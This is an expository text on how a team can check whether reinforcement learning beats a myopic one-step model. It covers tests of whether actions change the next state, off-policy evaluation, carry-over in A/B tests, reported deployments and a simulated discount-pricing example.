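A team with a one-step model can often find out whether looking ahead would help before it builds a system that optimises long-term value. The easiest check is whether actions change the next state at all. If they do, the team can estimate whether the change affects long-term value enough to alter a decision. Comparing complete policies comes last because it takes the most data. All these checks assume the reward is correct, so a team with a faulty reward should fix it first.

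### Do actions change the next state?

A problem's setup often suggests whether it needs long-run optimisation. Gazi and colleagues note that researchers often assume a contextual bandit when each decision concerns a different person, as when a trial assigns each new participant to a treatment. When a program makes many decisions about the same person, the problem is unlikely to be a bandit.

Some cases are less clear. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) considers an app that sends walking prompts. If prompts annoy people, each one affects how they respond later. But if people's states depend mainly on their work schedules, a bandit algorithm may do well and need less data.

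Epperlein, Overko and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Algorithms from Probabilistic Structure Estimation*, answer the question with a likelihood-ratio test:

1. Count how often each state followed each combination of state and action.
2. Fit one model in which the next state depends only on the current state, and another in which it also depends on the action.
3. Calculate the probability that each model gives to the recorded states. Call these ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.
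4. Compute L = 2 ln(ℓ₁/ℓ₀) and check whether chance alone could easily produce a value that large.

Suppose 8 of 40 novices become skilled after an answer and 18 of 40 after a hint. Then the likelihood-ratio statistic L is 5.8. If hints and answers had the same effect, L would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the data suggest that the choice between them affects whether novices become skilled.

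With N states and A actions, the second model has N(N−1)(A−1) more parameters than the first. For 50 states and three actions, the difference is 4,900 parameters. Epperlein and colleagues collected 7,500 observations before running the test on problems of that size. Their program then repeats the test at every step, using Q-learning with γ = 0.9 if the test detects an effect and γ = 0 otherwise.

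On random problems with ten states, the program wrongly chose the far-sighted method in less than 1% of checks and the myopic one in less than 2%. With 50 states, it never wrongly chose the far-sighted method, and wrongly chose the myopic one in 1–3% of checks. When it missed a real effect, it mostly did so early. In a simulated market, weaker effects took longer to detect.

Zhang and colleagues instead start from the team's own estimate p of the probability that the problem is a bandit. After seeing the data, the probability becomes

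1 / (1 + K(1−p)/p)

where K is how many times more likely the data are if actions affect the next state than if they don't. With p = 0.9 and K = 27, the probability falls to 25%. The program would then use a bandit algorithm for the next episode with probability 25%, and a far-sighted one otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on River Swim, a row of six states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. Moving left always works, while moving right often fails. In a bandit version, the next state was random whatever the program did. Starting from p = 0.9, the program reached the correct conclusion in both versions. It had lower regret than a purely far-sighted algorithm in the bandit version and similar regret in the original. They acknowledge that these problems are simple and that the method relies on the environment not changing over time.

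A team can also skip the test and use a general algorithm. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2018) proves that one such algorithm eventually has nearly the best regret possible in a bandit, even if nobody specifies that the problem is one. In a bandit, a mistake reduces only the current reward, because it can't lead to a worse state. As the algorithm learns that all next states have similar expected values, it stops exploring how to reach them.

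But "eventually" can be a long time, because the bound includes a fixed amount of regret from learning that the problem is a bandit. With ten states, two actions, ten-step episodes and a 5% chance of the rarest state, this amount is larger than the main term until about 5 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) improved the general bounds. Zhang and colleagues' method had lower regret than either algorithm in their own simulations.

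All of these methods can miss an effect on something that nobody recorded. If the app records only the weather and the time of day, prompts will seem to have no effect on the next state, even if they are wearing people out. Adding a count of recent prompts to the state can reveal the effect. The methods can also find an effect that doesn't exist. If students get more hints when they are alert, and nobody records alertness, the hints can appear to cause progress that would have happened anyway. Choosing actions at random for a while prevents this second mistake.

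### Is the change worth anything?

An action can change the next state without changing the best decision. Epperlein and colleagues describe a broker who repeatedly buys from one of two suppliers. Supplier 1 gives a reward of 15 when its price is low and 2 when the price is high. Supplier 2 always gives 1, so the myopic choice is always supplier 1.

Suppose supplier 1 raises a low price half the time, and cuts a high price half the time if the broker keeps buying. The myopic broker then earns an average of 8.5. The broker could instead buy from supplier 2 whenever supplier 1's price is high, hoping that supplier 1 will cut its price to win the broker back.

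| Chance of a price cut if the broker buys elsewhere | Average reward from buying elsewhere when the price is high |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 |
| 55% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 9.6 |

When the chance of a price cut is 55%, the broker's choice affects the price, and the effect would be detectable in a long enough log. But the myopic policy remains better until that chance reaches about 58%.

The team should therefore compare the myopic action's lead in immediate reward with the alternative's gain in later reward. If the log contains random actions, the team can estimate the later gain by averaging the discounted rewards that followed each action, excluding the first reward, and taking the difference. These averages include effects that work through unrecorded variables. If the confidence interval for the later gain is entirely below the lead, there is no reason to switch. If it is entirely above, the alternative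 is better. If it includes the lead, the team needs more data.

Like a single round of policy improvement, this calculation can miss actions that help only in combination, such as giving the first of two hints when both are needed.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Importance sampling, a basic method of off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old policy was. For each decision in a history, it multiplies that history's weight by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

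Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always picks a particular one in each situation. Each matching decision doubles a history's weight, and any mismatch reduces it to zero. After ten decisions, about one history in 1,024 has a weight of 1,024 and the rest have zero. The estimate is right on average but, as with the sepsis records, it depends on very few histories. The variance of the weight after H decisions is 2^H − 1, so it roughly doubles with each additional decision.

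For a simulated home-visiting programme in which the old and new policies often agreed, Rawat calculated the variance as 2.8 after 4 decisions, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. Estimating the variance from 100,000 simulated histories gave a lower figure for 64 decisions than for 32, because the histories with the largest weights were too rare to appear in the sample. The estimate can therefore look stable when it is badly wrong.

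The next table compares several methods on 500 simulated histories of 64 decisions each. It gives the typical error as a percentage of the policy's true value.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Weight each whole history | 285% |
| Weight each reward by the decisions up to that point | 206% |
| Combine those weights with a model of long-run value | 124% |
| Weight by how often each policy reaches each state | 13% |
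| Use only a model of long-run value | 3% |

The last two methods did well partly because the simulation had only five states, and all of them were recorded. When Rawat gave the model-only method an incorrect model in a shorter version of the problem, its typical error doubled.

Even a suitable method can give an inconclusive answer on real data. Rawat describes an analysis of 37 people in the first HeartSteps trial. It estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would increase steps in the next half-hour by about 22% compared with sending none. But the confidence interval included zero effect, and the analysis couldn't show that this policy was better than always sending suggestions.

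### Keeping people on one policy

The most direct check is a randomised experiment that assigns each person to one policy and keeps them on it long enough for delayed effects to appear. If people affect one another, as drivers and passengers do, a company can assign whole regions instead.

Randomising individual decisions can give the wrong answer when one decision affects the results of later ones, an effect called carry-over. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) gives an example from ride-sharing, where the choice of driver for one trip can leave a later passenger waiting so long that they cancel. Standard methods usually assume that there is no carry-over.

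*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example from the video app Douyin. Suppose people watch high-definition videos for 20 minutes and ordinary ones for 15, but always leave after 30 minutes. High definition has no effect on total viewing time. If each video is randomly assigned to one of the two formats, everyone watches two videos, and watches the second for whatever time is left. High-definition videos are watched for 16.25 minutes on average and ordinary ones for 13.75, so the experiment wrongly shows a gain of 2.5 minutes per video.

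*When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) explains that randomising each decision between two policies produces a mix of states that generally differs from the mix either policy would produce if used throughout. The difference between the two groups therefore doesn't measure the effect of switching everyone from one policy to the other.

When a company can't keep people on one policy, it can correct part of the error. Farias and colleagues credit each video with all the viewing time from that point until the person leaves. In the example, this total doesn't depend on the video's format, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. They call the method "differences in Qs", following *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022). The remaining error is proportional to the square of the treatment's effect on the next state, so it is much smaller when that effect is small. In a large simulation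 of Douyin, the method had a 99% lower mean squared error than the best alternative.

Researchers are also trying to shorten long experiments by learning how states change and projecting the results forward. *Improving the Estimation of Lifetime Effects in A/B Testing via Treatment Locality* (2024) studies this approach for lasting changes such as regular coupons. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) notes that the short experiment must adequately cover the states the new policy would eventually lead to.

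### Where reinforcement learning has worked in practice

Rawat recommends reinforcement learning only when actions change later states and when rewards are delayed. The second condition is too strict if it refers only to the delay between an action and its own reward. In the advertising simulator described earlier, myopic bidding lost about a third of the profit even when purchases were immediate, because each advert made later ones less effective.

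Rawat's other criteria concern whether a project is practical:

- The company makes the decision very often and gets frequent feedback.
- The program controls one narrow part of a system that already works.
- The logs record the probability of each action.
- Mistakes are limited and reversible, and the old system can take over.
- The company can measure the result with some kind of experiment.

If a myopic rule or a standard optimiser already captures most of the available value, reinforcement learning adds risk for little benefit. Most of the survey's confirmed deployments fit this profile.

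| System | What the program sets | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi ride dispatch | Value of a driver's location | Switching every three hours in five cities | Driver income up 1.3% |
| Budget hotels in Shanghai | Average room discount | Five hotels against a weighted mix of others | Revenue per available room up 11.8% |
| Alibaba stock control | Target stock level | Actual results against a simulation of the old policy | Stock held for one to two fewer days, with no more shortages |
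| Cooling in two buildings | Equipment settings | Alternating days for about three months | 9% and 13% less energy |
| YouTube video compression | Compression of each frame | Share of live traffic | Average of 4% fewer bits |

The cooling experiment also had carry-over, so the researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each change of controller, when the building was still responding to the previous one.

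According to Rawat, improvements over well-tuned existing systems are typically 1–2%, while simulations and tests on historical data have reported gains from tens of percent to more than 100%. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because the old system was often a set of rules rather than a one-step model trained on the same data. Rawat's survey found no confirmed deployments in healthcare and only historical tests in finance. It also counts InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, although its training treated each reply as a complete one-step problem.

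### A discount that changes what customers expect

Rawat also simulated a shop that chooses a discount for each of 40 customers, from 0% to 25%. The full price is 1 and the product costs 0.30, so a sale at discount d earns 0.70 − d. Customers compare d with r, the average discount so far. A typical customer buys with probability 1/(1+e^(−x)), where

x = 1 − 1.5(1−d) + 2.5(d−r)

If the discount is smaller than customers expect, the 2.5 becomes 3.75, because disappointment has a stronger effect.

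One test is whether the discount changes the next state. Each new customer's characteristics are random, so if the shop logs only those, the problem looks like a contextual bandit. The discount's effect appears once the shop adds the average past discount to the state. If the first ten customers pay full price and the next gets 15% off, the average rises from 0 to 1.4%.

*Does the change affect later reward enough to alter the decision?* When customers expect no discount, 15% off earns 0.289 on average and full price earns 0.264, so the myopic shop offers the discount. But with γ = 0.95 and no further discounts, offering it to the eleventh customer costs about 0.07 in later profit, nearly three times the immediate gain of 0.025. Near the end, after 35 customers, the later cost is only about 0.01, so the discount is worthwhile and the shop no longer needs to look ahead.

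*Which policy is best?* Rawat compared six policies using 500 recorded histories, each covering 40 customers. One log contained random discounts, and another came from a mixture of seven past pricing policies. The estimates below use a model of long-run value and are averages over ten repetitions. (To make evaluation easier, the policies other than random discounts also chose at random some of the time.)

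| Policy | True value | Estimate from random discounts | Estimate from past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 3.95 | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| 5% discount | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| 10% discount | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Learned by offline reinforcement learning | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Random discounts | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Myopic | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.66 |

Full price is the best policy, but estimates from the log of random discounts rank the myopic policy above it. Customers in that log usually expect a discount, so it contains little evidence about customers who expect none. The log from the past policies covers a wider range of expectations, and estimates from it rank the top three policies correctly. The problem needs foresight, but the best of these policies, full price, is a simple rule, and the policy learned by reinforcement learning is barely better than the myopic one.

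A live test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the shop randomly gives half the customers in one market 15% off, so the average discount settles at 7.5%. Typical customers with the discount then bring in 0.263 in profit each and the others 0.220, so the discount appears to raise profit by 20%. But if everyone gets 15% off, customers come to expect it and bring in only 0.237 each, which is 10% less than the 0.264 they bring in if nobody ever gets a discount.

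The shop should therefore assign each whole market to a single policy. With 40 customers per market, chance alone gives the total discounted profit a standard deviation of about 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.34 difference between full price and the myopic policy, the shop would need roughly 140 markets for each policy.
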